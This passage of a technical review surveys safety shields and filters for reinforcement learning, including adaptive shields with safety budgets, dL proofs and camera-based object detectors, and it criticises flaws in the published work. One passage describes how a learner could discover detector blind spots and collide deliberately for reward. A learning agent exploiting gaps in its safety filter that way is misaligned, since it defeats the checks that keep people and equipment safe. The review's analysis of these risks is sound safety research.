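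### Shields learned from data

Sometimes nobody can write even one adequate candidate model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build a finite model from the learner's own experience. Their software arranges all recorded sequences of actions and outcomes in a tree and merges points that seem to behave alike. From the merged model it computes a temporal-logic shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues, and it repeats this process regularly during training. Merging lets the shield block actions that the learner has never tried. For example, if a robot hits a wall after reaching a spot by one route, the shield can stop it from hitting the same wall after reaching that spot by another route.

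Early in training the learner has little data, and hasty merging could make safe actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a long enough sequence of recorded behaviour. They also treat actions with no recorded outcome as safe, because otherwise the learner could not explore. Model update learning does the opposite and forbids an action until every remaining candidate permits it. Waga and colleagues' safety theorem applies only once the learned model correctly reproduces the real system's behaviour, and the learner can have many accidents before then.

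They tested the method on seven simulated tasks and trained 30 controllers for each. The method reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with two robots, and by about 77 per cent in a car-racing task. But the finished grid-world controllers were safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent without a shield, probably because the shield also blocked some useful exploration.

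In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) train neural networks to predict how a compressed internal description of the environment will change, and another network to recognise which of these internal states violate the safety requirement. Before each action, the shield simulates a few possible futures and picks a different action if too many of them end in a violation. The researchers acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. The learner also has to visit unsafe states to learn to recognise them, and the shield stays off at first because an untrained shield might block every action.

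One of their tasks closely resembles the braking train. A car on a straight road should get near the edge of a cliff without going over, and at each step its controls have a 10 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. During training, cars with the learned shield violated the safety requirement 58 times on average, compared with 90 times without a shield. A shield with access to the simulator's own program reduced this to 24. An expert model is the better choice for a problem whose physics fits in two equations. Their method is meant for environments with camera images and complicated motion, where nobody can easily write such equations.

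Several papers from 2026 come closer to the idea behind model update learning by using ranges of models instead of single estimates. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an adversary chooses the unknown probabilities, and it permits only policies that meet the safety threshold whatever the adversary chooses. The paper also proves that the shield permits every such policy. Building the shield requires data from earlier runs or a simulator.

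*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses data collected during training. An expert supplies the possible transitions between states, and the software estimates an interval for the probability of each. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the application's limit is 20. A *robust* shield blocks the action because the risk might be 30 per cent, while an *optimistic* one allows it because the risk might be only 10. The robust shield is safer but can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would narrow the interval. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits the safest available action and any that are nearly as safe. The 2019 algorithm has no comparable rule for when its usual test gives no guidance.

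These methods limit the probability of a violation but do not rule it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that shields with learned models can provide provable safety if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy. Without an expert model, those guarantees have to come from statistics.

The same use of ranges works for monitoring alone. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider a plane about to land whose cameras imperfectly report the positions of vehicles moving on the ground. Their monitor calculates the risk under every model within the learned intervals and reports the highest. If the true model lies within the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would report from the same observations. The monitor only raises an alarm, so the designer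 still has to decide what the plane should do next.

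## Estimating unknown quantities within a safety budget

A finite list of candidate models works for a train whose brakes have one of two known strengths. Most unknown quantities, however, can take any value in a range, and a candidate that covers the whole range never becomes less cautious. Feng and colleagues designed *adaptive shields* to narrow the range. An expert proves one dL model that contains symbols for the limits of each unknown quantity. While the machine operates, the filter replaces these symbols with numbers and tightens the limits as measurements come in. Because the measurements are noisy, each tightening has a small probability of being wrong. The designer sets a maximum for the total of these probabilities, called the *safety budget*.

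### One proof for a range of brakes

In the main example, the learner commands an acceleration $u$ between $-B$ and $A$, and the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$. The positive factor $\theta$ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and $\varphi$ is a constant offset. Neither is known, but the filter has a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\theta}$ on $\theta$, and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$ on $\varphi$. It permits a command $u$ if

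$$x + vT + \frac{(\bar{\theta}u+\bar{\varphi})T^2}{2} + \frac{\big(v+(\bar{\theta}u+\bar{\varphi})T\big)^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B-\bar{\varphi})} \le e.$$

This is the earlier acceleration test under the pessimistic assumption that the train accelerates as strongly as the bounds allow and then brakes as weakly as they allow.

Let $\varphi$ be zero, with $A = 2$, $B = 4$, $T = 1$ and a speed of 10 metres per second. If $\theta$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, the train might accelerate at 2.2 and brake at 2.8 metres per second squared, so it needs 37.7 metres of free track before it may accelerate. Once measurements narrow the range to 0.75–0.8, it needs 33.2 metres. The proof stays the same because it holds for all bounds that satisfy its assumptions.

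The printed test is wrong for gentle braking. It multiplies every command by $\bar{\theta}$, which is the worst case for accelerating but the best case for braking. Suppose the train has 24 metres left and the bounds on $\theta$ are 0.7 and 1.1. The test permits the command $u = -1$ because it assumes a deceleration of 1.1 and so requires only 23.6 metres. If $\theta$ is 0.7, the train is 14.35 metres from $e$ after one second and needs 15.4 metres to stop. Using $\underline{\theta}$ for braking commands would correct this, but the test would still treat a train that stops during the cycle as rolling backwards, as the example of Hunt and colleagues does. The version that Feng and colleagues published in April 2025 contains the same test, but none of their case studies uses it.

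### What the expert has to prove

Software turns the specification into a filter and a set of dL formulas. In these formulas, Assum stands for fixed assumptions such as $\theta > 0$, and Bound for the claim that all current bounds are true.

| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| A permitted cycle preserves the invariant | $\text{Assum} \wedge \text{Bound} \wedge \text{Inv} \rightarrow [\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}]\,\text{Inv}$ |
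| The invariant implies safety | $\text{Assum} \wedge \text{Bound} \wedge \text{Inv} \rightarrow \text{safe}$ |
| Some action is always available | $\text{Assum} \wedge \text{Bound} \wedge \text{Inv} \rightarrow \langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}$ |
| Inference is sound | for each rule that computes a bound, the measurement equations imply that the bound is true once the noise is added back |

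The expert must also show that tightening a bound never makes the invariant false. The train's invariant requires a free distance of at least $v^2/2(\underline{\theta}B-\bar{\varphi})$. At 10 metres per second, raising $\underline{\theta}$ from 0.7 to 0.75 reduces this distance from 17.9 to 16.7 metres, so a train that satisfied the invariant before the change still satisfies it.

An invariant based on the midpoint of the two bounds on $\theta$ would fail this requirement. The midpoint of 0.7 and 1.1 is 0.9, which gives a stopping distance of 13.9 metres. After the range narrows to 0.75–0.8, the midpoint is 0.775 and the stopping distance is 16.1 metres. A train with 15 metres left would count as safe before the measurement and unsafe after it, although it had not moved, so the safety proof would no longer cover it.

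If a specification has no unknown functions and its differential equations have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can decide all of these formulas. The case studies of Feng and colleagues go beyond this class of specifications and produced 32 formulas. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, such as a single value for a variable. The researchers estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. None of the formulas involves probability, so the expert need not reason about statistics in dL.

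### A track with an unknown slope

Some unknowns are not single numbers. On a hilly track, gravity adds a term $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration that depends on its position, so $v' = a + f(x)$. The specification assumes that $f$ never exceeds a known limit $F$, which is smaller than $B$, and never falls below $-A$. It also assumes that the slope changes gradually:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le k\,|x-y| \quad \text{for all positions } x \text{ and } y.$$

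Such a function is *Lipschitz* with constant $k$, so a measurement at one position also bounds the slope at nearby positions.

In one case study, $B$ is 4, $F$ is 3, $k$ is 0.0025 and the train starts at 30 metres per second. If only $F$ is known, the filter must use the worst-case braking rate of $4 - 3 = 1$ metre per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 450 metres. Suppose measurements then establish that $f$ is at most zero at the train's position. Within the next 450 metres, $f$ can rise to at most $0.0025 \times 450 = 1.125$. The train therefore brakes at no less than $4 - 1.125 = 2.875$ metres per second squared and stops within 157 metres. Repeating the argument with 157 metres would reduce the distance to about 125, but the specification applies it only once.

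A bound on $f$ at the train's present position may no longer hold once the train moves. The model therefore includes a variable $y$ that starts at the latest bound and grows at the rate $kv$, the fastest the real slope term could change. At 30 metres per second, $y$ grows by 0.075 each second. Because the invariant uses $y$, it remains valid during the cycle.

Many other adaptive methods describe an unknown term like $f$ with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that specifies in advance which functions are likely. Feng and colleagues argue that this makes safety depend on assumptions that are almost impossible to validate by experiment. An engineer could at least check $F$ and $k$ against the railway's construction standards or a survey of the track.

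### Bounds from noisy measurements

Suppose the train measures the slope term at position $x_i$ and obtains $\omega_i = f(x_i) - \eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The Lipschitz condition then gives, for the present position $x$,

$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k|x-x_i| + \eta_i.$$

The filter knows everything on the right except the noise. To reduce the effect of the noise, it averages several measurements with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1:

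$$f(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x-x_i|\big) + \sum_i \lambda_i\eta_i.$$

If the errors are independent, their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. For a failure probability $\varepsilon$, let $z_\varepsilon$ be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The bound

$$\bar{f} = \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x-x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

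is then too low with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a single measurement needs a noise margin of about 2.4 metres per second squared. With 25 equally weighted measurements, the margin falls by a factor of five, to 0.48.

More measurements do not always give a better bound, because the older ones come from further away. If the train takes one measurement per second at 30 metres per second and $k$ is 0.0025, the latest 25 measurements are 360 metres away on average. The distance term then adds 0.9, for a total margin of about 1.4. Using only the latest ten measurements reduces the total to 1.1.

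The train with unknown $\theta$ and $\varphi$ needs a different calculation. If it measures its acceleration under two different commands, $\varphi$ cancels out of the difference:

$$\theta = \frac{\omega_j - \omega_i}{u_j-u_i} + \frac{\eta_j-\eta_i}{u_j-u_i}.$$

For commands of −4 and 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$, one pair of measurements gives $\theta$ to within 0.56 at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ for each bound. Narrowing the range to 0.75–0.8 would take about 500 separate pairs, so the filter would take a long time to become less restrictive with a sensor this noisy.

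### Choosing estimates before seeing the data

An *inference policy* chooses how many measurements to average and how much of the budget to allocate to a bound, which the proof leaves open. The designer can write this policy by hand or train it along with the driving policy. A poor inference policy makes the train slower but not unsafe, as long as its choices of weights and failure probabilities do not depend on the measured values.

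Suppose the train takes 20 readings of the same slope and turns each into a bound with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If a policy kept only the lowest bound, that bound would be too low whenever any of the 20 was, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many tests and reports only the favourable results. Their inference policy can use the fact that a measurement exists and where the train took it, but the software inserts the measured value only after the policy has made its choices.

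For a similar reason, the filter never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle. A reading that happens to be too low can lead to a low bound, which lets the train accelerate and reach a different position. The train's position then depends on the error in the reading, so a policy that chose its weights by position could favour readings that are too low without seeing their values. Several calculations within one cycle can share a measurement, because the policy makes all of its choices before the software reads any values. The filter can also reuse bounds from earlier cycles. If $\bar{f}_i$ is a bound established at $x_i$, then $\bar{f}_i + k|x-x_i|$ is a valid bound at $x$ and uses no more of the safety budget.

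Each new estimate reduces the budget by the failure probability that the policy chose for it, even if the estimate is no tighter than the old one. The software skips any estimate whose failure probability exceeds the remaining budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops making statistical estimates and the filter keeps using the bounds it has.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

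Theorem 4.4 applies if the specification's assumptions are correct and the initial state satisfies the invariant with initial bounds that are true. For a safety budget $\varepsilon$, it states that

$$\Pr\big(s_t \models \text{safe for every step } t\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

whatever the learner and the inference policy do. The proof uses the same induction as for a fixed model, with the added condition that all bounds are true. In each cycle, this condition fails with at most the probability that the filter spends in that cycle, and all these amounts together cannot exceed the budget. The guarantee therefore has no time limit. A train that has spent its budget adds no further statistical risk, however long it runs.

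In a fixed environment, one budget can cover all of training. If each training episode has a new environment, the filter needs new bounds and a new budget each time, and the risks add up across episodes. With a budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode, the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes is at most $10^{-3}$.

*The model must have the right form*, meaning that it must be accurate for the true values of the unknowns. If the model treats $\theta$ as constant but brakes weaken when hot, early measurements can give the filter wrong bounds. Suppose the bounds on $\theta$ are 0.75 and 0.8, and a train with 33.3 metres left accelerates for one second from 10 metres per second. If $\theta$ is 0.8 during that second and then falls to 0.7, the train has 22.5 metres left and needs 24 to stop. The filter only tightens its bounds, and its algorithm includes no model monitor that could detect the change.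 Georgescu and colleagues describe the method as adapting bounded parameters within a fixed proof structure, whereas their own software repairs the specification.

*The noise must follow the stated distribution.* Averaging does not remove an error that all the measurements share. If a badly calibrated sensor always reads 0.5 too low, a bound from 25 measurements with a margin of 0.48 is wrong about 60 per cent of the time, instead of the intended once in a million. A bound from a single measurement has a wider margin of 2.4 and would be wrong about once in 11,000 times.

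*The errors must be independent.* If a sensor's error persists for several seconds, 25 readings in quick succession contain much less information than the formula assumes. The learner must also not see the raw readings, because its actions could otherwise depend on errors that the filter treats as independent.

Like the theorem for JSC, Theorem 4.4 also treats the train's measured position and speed as exact.

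*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* describes a different way to handle hidden properties such as a robot's mass or friction. Its filter estimates them with learned functions, predicts future risks and sets its error margins by conformal prediction, which bases them on the size of past prediction errors. The method also gives probabilistic guarantees, but it does not include a dL proof about the robot's motion.

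### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in four simulated tasks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neural networks. They compared three learners: one without a shield, one with an adaptive shield, and one with a fixed shield that never tightened its initial bounds. The two baselines also received the estimates as information, so the adaptive learner did not simply know more. The safety budget was $10^{-3}$ for the whole of training in the first task and $10^{-7}$ per episode in the others. The results are averages over three training runs:

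| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
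| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The theorem predicts this for simulators that satisfy its assumptions, but no practical number of test runs could confirm a failure probability as small as $10^{-7}$. The experiments are more informative about performance. The adaptive shield clearly outperformed the fixed one in every task and came close to the unshielded learner in all but the first.

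In the one-hill task, a train starts 1,000 metres from a station and must stop within the last 100 metres. It earns 10 for stopping there, loses 10 for passing the station, and loses 0.05 for each one-second step. If every trip succeeded, the returns correspond to trips of about 34 seconds without a shield, 60 with the adaptive shield and 90 with the fixed one.

The sensor noise here is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, so the formula for normal noise does not apply, and the researchers instead used inequalities that hold for many distributions. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the limits of the noise, gives a margin of about 0.35 for 20 measurements at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives about 39, far above the known limit of 3. A learner using Chebyshev's inequality therefore had a return of 5.4, no better than the fixed shield.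 Even Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for 20 measurements. Since the noise never exceeds 0.3, adding 0.3 to a single reading gives a smaller margin that never fails and uses none of the safety budget.

Anyone repeating the experiment may also need to correct the unit for the hill's height, which is probably a misprint. As printed, the height varies by only 22 centimetres either way, which would change the train's acceleration by less than 0.002 metres per second squared. If the heights are in kilometres, the largest slope term is about 59 per cent of $F$ in all three train settings.

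The second task gives the train a new track in every episode, so it can learn an inference policy that works on different tracks. The researchers compared this policy with two handwritten ones, one that combined all available measurements at every step and one that did so every 20 steps.

| Setting | Every step | Every 20 steps | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 9.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
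| Regular tracks, noisy sensor | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

On irregular tracks, measurements soon go out of date, and the sensor is accurate enough that averaging is unnecessary. On regular tracks, old measurements remain useful, and the sensor is noisy, so large batches are worthwhile. The learned policy adapted to both settings and used none of its budget in the last few steps, when the train had to brake anyway. Feng and colleagues write that it matched the best handwritten policy in both settings, but its return on irregular tracks was half a point lower. The reward in this task also includes a bonus for unused budget, so the returns do not measure travel time alone.

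*Crossing a river.* A robot must cross a bridge at night without knowing where the bridge is. The safety condition depends on this unknown position, since the robot must be on the bridge whenever it is at the river. With its lamp on, the robot can measure the bridge's position from within 5 metres, more accurately as it nears the river. Using the lamp reduces the reward at each step. The filter permits a crossing only at a point that lies on the bridge for every bridge position within the current bounds. The bridge extends 2 metres along the river, so no such point exists until the bounds are at most 2 metres apart.

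The learned policy approaches the river, turns on the lamp, follows the bank until it detects the bridge, then uses some of its safety budget and crosses. The filter does not directly reward these actions, but the robot learns to look for information because it cannot cross without it. With the fixed shield, the robot never crosses, and its return of −5.0 equals the penalty for 50 steps with the lamp off. The printed specification contains a mistake that would let a robot on the bridge walk sideways into the river, but the formulas that the researchers proved contain the correct test.

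The last task is based on ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system. Two aircraft will meet in 40 seconds, and the learner must keep its own aircraft far enough above or below the other one. The paper gives the required separation as 500 metres in one place and 200 in another. If the other aircraft follows the system's rules, it never accelerates towards the learner's altitude from the side where it started. Otherwise, the filter must allow for a hostile manoeuvre. With 30 seconds left and a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, ruling out such a manoeuvre reduces the other aircraft's possible change in altitude by 1,350 metres.

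The learner receives two pieces of evidence, from a radio call after 5 seconds and an analysis of the flight path after 10. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly classifying an aircraft as compliant. Relying on one positive result would exceed the budget of $10^{-7}$, but the probability that two independent results are both wrong is $10^{-8}$. When both are positive, the learned policy makes a gentler manoeuvre. Assuming that each encounter lasted the full 40 steps, the unshielded learner crashed in about 10 per cent of encounters during both training and testing, so training did not make it safer.

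Feng and colleagues also varied the per-episode budget. In the aircraft task, the return rose from 6.0 at $10^{-9}$ to 6.6 at $10^{-7}$, 8.9 at $10^{-3}$ and 10.1 at $10^{-1}$. One positive result is enough at $10^{-3}$, but relying on even two would exceed a budget of $10^{-9}$. There were no crashes in this task at any of these budgets. On regular tracks with a noisy sensor, however, the learner crashed 124 times on average during training with a budget of $10^{-1}$, more than without a shield. Lowering the budget to $10^{-3}$ cut the average to 0.3 crashes and reduced the return only from 10.2 to 9.4.

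The filter added at most 15 per cent to the training time, although the researchers wrote it in unoptimised Python. Estimating the bounds accounted for nearly all of the extra time and took less than 3 milliseconds per step in every task. Feng and colleagues released the software in February 2025.

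## Reading the state from camera images

The filters described so far receive the train's position and speed as numbers. A camera supplies a grid of brightness values instead, and the acceleration test has no terms for these. Rewriting the model for pixels would be hard, even for an expert, because when the train moves forward one metre, thousands of pixels change in ways that depend on the light, the scenery and the shape of every visible object. No short differential equation describes this. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car that must stop at a stop sign. The proof treats the sign's position as known, but a real car has to find the sign in its sensor data.

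Hunt and colleagues put an *object detector*, a neural network that extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from each image, between the camera and the filter. The controller monitor uses these positions to check the learner's proposed action. If it rejects the action, a random permitted action replaces it. The policy is a separate network that still learns from the whole image.

The detector therefore has to recognise only the objects that matter for safety. Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier system, FOSSIL, which played the Atari game Road Runner. The player must avoid a car and a coyote and pick up bird seed. The seed affects the score but not safety, so the filter can ignore it while the policy learns about it from the image. FOSSIL found objects by comparing the image with stored templates, and Hunt and colleagues replaced this template matching with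 a trained detector.

### Training the detector

Training the detector requires only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. Software pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations. Because the software sets each object's position, nobody has to label the images by hand. Each round of training uses 20,000 such images.

The detector divides an image into cells of four by four pixels. For each cell and each type of object, it estimates the probability that the cell contains the centre of an object of that type. The software reports an object if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Two further outputs correct the object's position within the cell.

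One picture per object is enough here because the test environments are simple drawings. The published code, IBM's *vsrl framework*, also draws the environments from stored pictures, so the objects probably look almost exactly the same in operation as in training. For visually complex settings such as the real world, IBM considers a good pre-trained detector essential.

### Four assumptions and a theorem about detected positions

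Let $\psi(s)$ be the positions that the detector extracts from image $s$. The safety theorem has four assumptions:

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| Every detected position is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one | nowhere in the printed proof, but it connects detected positions to real ones |
| The start is safe, and a safe action is always available | the start of the induction, and the choice of a replacement action |
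| The physical part permits every change from $\psi(s_i)$ to $\psi(s_{i+1})$ that can occur | each cycle preserves the invariant |
| The controller part describes what the executed actions do | each cycle preserves the invariant |

The proof uses the same induction as for an accurate model with known positions, but applies it to the detected positions. It shows that $\psi(s_i)$ satisfies the safety condition at every step. This does not guarantee that the train is safe, because the detected distance to an obstacle can be positive when the real distance is zero. Under the first assumption, a large enough margin in the safety condition does guarantee it.

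Two of the assumptions need correction. The safe-start assumption requires only that the first detected state satisfy the safety condition. The induction works only if that state satisfies init, which for the train also requires enough room to stop. The version of the proof with its own list of conditions correctly requires init.

The assumption about physics is more problematic because it applies to detected positions, which contain errors. Suppose a train with $B = 4$ is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 13.1 metres from $e$, but the detected distance is 13.6 metres. The train brakes for one second and covers 8 metres. It is now 5.1 metres from $e$, but the detected distance is 4.6 metres. The detected distance has shrunk by 9 metres, which the equations do not permit, even though the brakes work perfectly and both readings are within half a metre of the truth.

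This can leave the filter without a permitted action. Once its sign is corrected, the introductory example of Hunt and colleagues tests braking as well as acceleration. With a margin of 1 metre, the test permits braking at first, since 12.6 metres is more than the 12.5 the train needs. A second later the train needs 4.5 metres but the test counts only 3.6, so it rejects even braking. The train actually has 5.1 metres and should keep braking.

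A sounder argument applies the invariant to the true positions. If the filter subtracts the largest possible error from the detected distance before each acceleration test, every acceleration that passes is also safe for the true distance. The ordinary proof then covers the real train if braking is always permitted and the physical part of the model accurately describes the train's motion. The detected positions no longer have to follow the equations. Mitsch and Platzer similarly include sensor uncertainty in their water tank model.

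### Margins for position and speed

If the camera locates both the train and the obstacle, errors in each position affect the estimated distance between them. Hunt and colleagues account for this in their example, where each position may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/2$ and the margin is $\varepsilon$. But their first assumption allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each position, which requires a margin of $2\varepsilon$. Combining that assumption with the example's margin would make the filter too permissive.

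With $A = 2$, $B = 4$ and $T = 1$, a train at 10 metres per second needs 29 metres to accelerate safely. If each position can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the filter should require a detected distance of 30 metres. If it requires only 29.5, the true distance may be 28.5, and the train could pass $e$ by half a metre.

Speed errors matter more than position errors, and the position bound does not cover them. In the three tasks with continuous motion, Hunt and colleagues assume that separate sensors measure the controlled vehicle's speed and heading. They call this reasonable but state no error bound for these sensors. If a train's sensor reads 10 metres per second when its true speed is 10.5, the train needs 31 metres to accelerate safely, but the filter requires only 30, so the train could overrun by about a metre. Near this speed, each additional metre per second requires about four more metres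 of track. The effect of a heading error also grows with distance. An error of 5 degrees moves a robot's path sideways by about 1.7 metres over 20 metres.

The software could also calculate speed from successive images, but position errors then cause large speed errors. If two images are taken a tenth of a second apart, and each has a position error of up to half a metre, the calculated speed can be wrong by 10 metres per second. Cruise control may also need the leader's speed, which the follower's own speed sensor does not measure. Hunt and colleagues do not explain how their filter would obtain it.

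Processing time adds to the position error. The researchers report that CenterNet, the type of detector they use, processes 52 to 142 images per second. If each image takes 7 to 19 milliseconds, a train at 10 metres per second moves up to 19 centimetres before the filter receives its position.

### Four tasks and their results

Hunt and colleagues tested the filter with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm for neural networks, in four simulated environments:

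- *XO.* On a small board, the learner earns 1 point for each X it collects and loses 1 for touching an O. It also loses 0.01 at each step. The filter receives the positions of the learner and the Os, but not of the Xs.
- *Cruise control.* A car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- *Goal finding.* A robot travels to a goal among obstacles, and the episode ends if it hits one.
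- *Pointmesses.* A robot collects scattered objects called pointmesses, which earn reward, and then goes to a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new pointmesses appear in its place.

In the last task, a robot could earn reward by deliberately hitting an obstacle and then cleaning up the result. A learner that only maximises reward has no reason to avoid the collision, but the filter blocks it whatever the reward. The published code includes a similar task in which a robot vacuum cleaner must not break vases.

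The 2020 version of the paper reports these medians over at least four training runs:

| Task | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with filter | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

A median of zero would allow a few runs with unsafe actions, but Hunt and colleagues write that the filter kept every environment perfectly safe from the beginning of training. The XO results are different in the 2021 version, where PPO has a reward of 10 with 14,108 unsafe actions, and the filtered learner has a reward of 14.5, still with no unsafe actions. The researchers do not explain the change. The 2021 version also replaces the earlier convergence theorem with the narrower and correct claim that an optimal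 policy in the filtered environment is the best safe policy.

The filter clearly helped in cruise control. In goal finding and pointmesses, both learners struggled to learn the task, so their similar rewards are little evidence of how much the filter reduces reward. In pointmesses, PPO took thousands of unsafe actions and still ended with slightly less reward than the filtered learner, so it had apparently not learned to gain reward by colliding. The filter prevented the collisions, but the experiment does not show that it can restrain a learner that has learned to collide deliberately for reward.

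Hunt and colleagues report neither the value of $\varepsilon$ nor the detector's measured errors. They also did not run a filter that used the simulator's exact positions, which would have shown how much the detector's errors reduced the reward. They write that they modified XO to test whether safe policies carry over to environments that differ slightly from the model, but the main text and appendices contain no results from that test.

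The closest published result comes from FOSSIL. Fulton and colleagues penalised the learner for proposing unsafe actions and measured how well safety carried over to other situations. The penalty lowered performance and did not steer the system away from unsafe states. The researchers call their experiments exploratory.

### When a detector has no error bound

The 2021 version of the paper has a better assessment of the assumptions than the 2020 version. In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called all four mild and reasonable for most practical systems. In 2021, they called the bounded error a strong assumption, because no method can verify it for an object detector and no convincing evidence shows that it covers the ways modern detectors fail.

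A safety margin doesn't help when the detector misses an object, because there is no position to add the margin to. If the detector gives an obstacle on the track a probability of 0.49, the obstacle is left off the list of positions, and the filter permits the train to accelerate as if the track were clear. The 2020 version assumes that the designer knows the maximum number of objects, but this isn't enough to tell whether one is missing. A false detection is less dangerous for a train, which would brake unnecessarily, but it could leave a robot with no permitted action.

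A fixed bound also works poorly for a camera on a real vehicle. Suppose a camera with an image scale of 1,000 pixels per radian is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road and measures an object's distance from how far below the horizon the object touches the ground. A one-pixel error then changes a distance of 10 metres by about 7 centimetres, but a distance of 100 metres by about 7 metres. A bound large enough for distant objects would make the filter far too cautious near a platform. This problem does not arise in the test environments, because their objects always have the same size in the image.

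Unusual images are a further risk, because a detector trained on one picture of a signal has no examples of signals in fog, behind a branch or covered in snow. An *adversarial image* is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misreads it. Hunt and colleagues suggest testing their detectors with tools for adversarial robustness. Such tools can establish that small changes to an image do not alter a network's output, but the output may still be wrong, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy.

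A learner can find weaknesses in the detector without anyone intending it. If the detector overlooks obstacles in one corner of the image, the filter permits collisions there. In the pointmesses task those collisions earn reward, so training would reinforce going to that corner. Random test images might rarely include the situations that training leads the robot into.

The system also omits the model monitor, so false alarms cannot switch the filter off, but nothing checks whether the detected motion is physically plausible. A monitor with enough tolerance for detection errors could still catch large mistakes. If each position is accurate to 0.5 metres and a train should move 11 metres, any detected movement outside 10 to 12 metres means that the detector or the physical model is wrong. A monitor could also check that an obstacle does not vanish between two images. Fulton and colleagues list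 such object permanence among the properties that engineers should verify for vision systems. Neither check would catch an object that the detector never found, or a distance that it always overestimates by the same amount.

Proving the detector correct is harder than proving the filter correct, because no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends concentrating verification on components whose correctness engineers can state explicitly. By that standard, the controller monitor is a good target for verification, and the detector needs another kind of evidence.

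### Calibrated sets of possible states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed bound with a statistical one. It turns each image into a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. For example, if a train may be 28 or 31 metres from $e$ and needs at least 29 metres to accelerate safely, it has to brake.

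Conformal prediction computes the sets from the detector's errors on images with known states. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the standard calculation. For $n$ calibration images and a failure probability $\alpha$, the error bound is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error. With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is the 990th smallest. An engineer can count a missed object as an infinite error. If the detector misses the object in ten or more of the 999 images, the bound is infinite, and the filter cannot use the detector's output at that failure probability.

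The guarantee applies to each image separately. At ten images per second, a failure probability $\alpha$ of 1 per cent allows an average of one wrong set every ten seconds. Not every wrong set causes an accident. Reducing $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$ would take about ten million calibration images.

Conformal prediction also requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be equally likely in any order. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that control can violate this condition. For instance, if an engineer calibrates a detector with images from cautious drivers and the learner then drives closer to obstacles, the new images will differ from the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues would like to guarantee that each permitted action is very likely to be safe, which they say would be straightforward if the calibration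 images came from the same distribution as the images during shielded operation.

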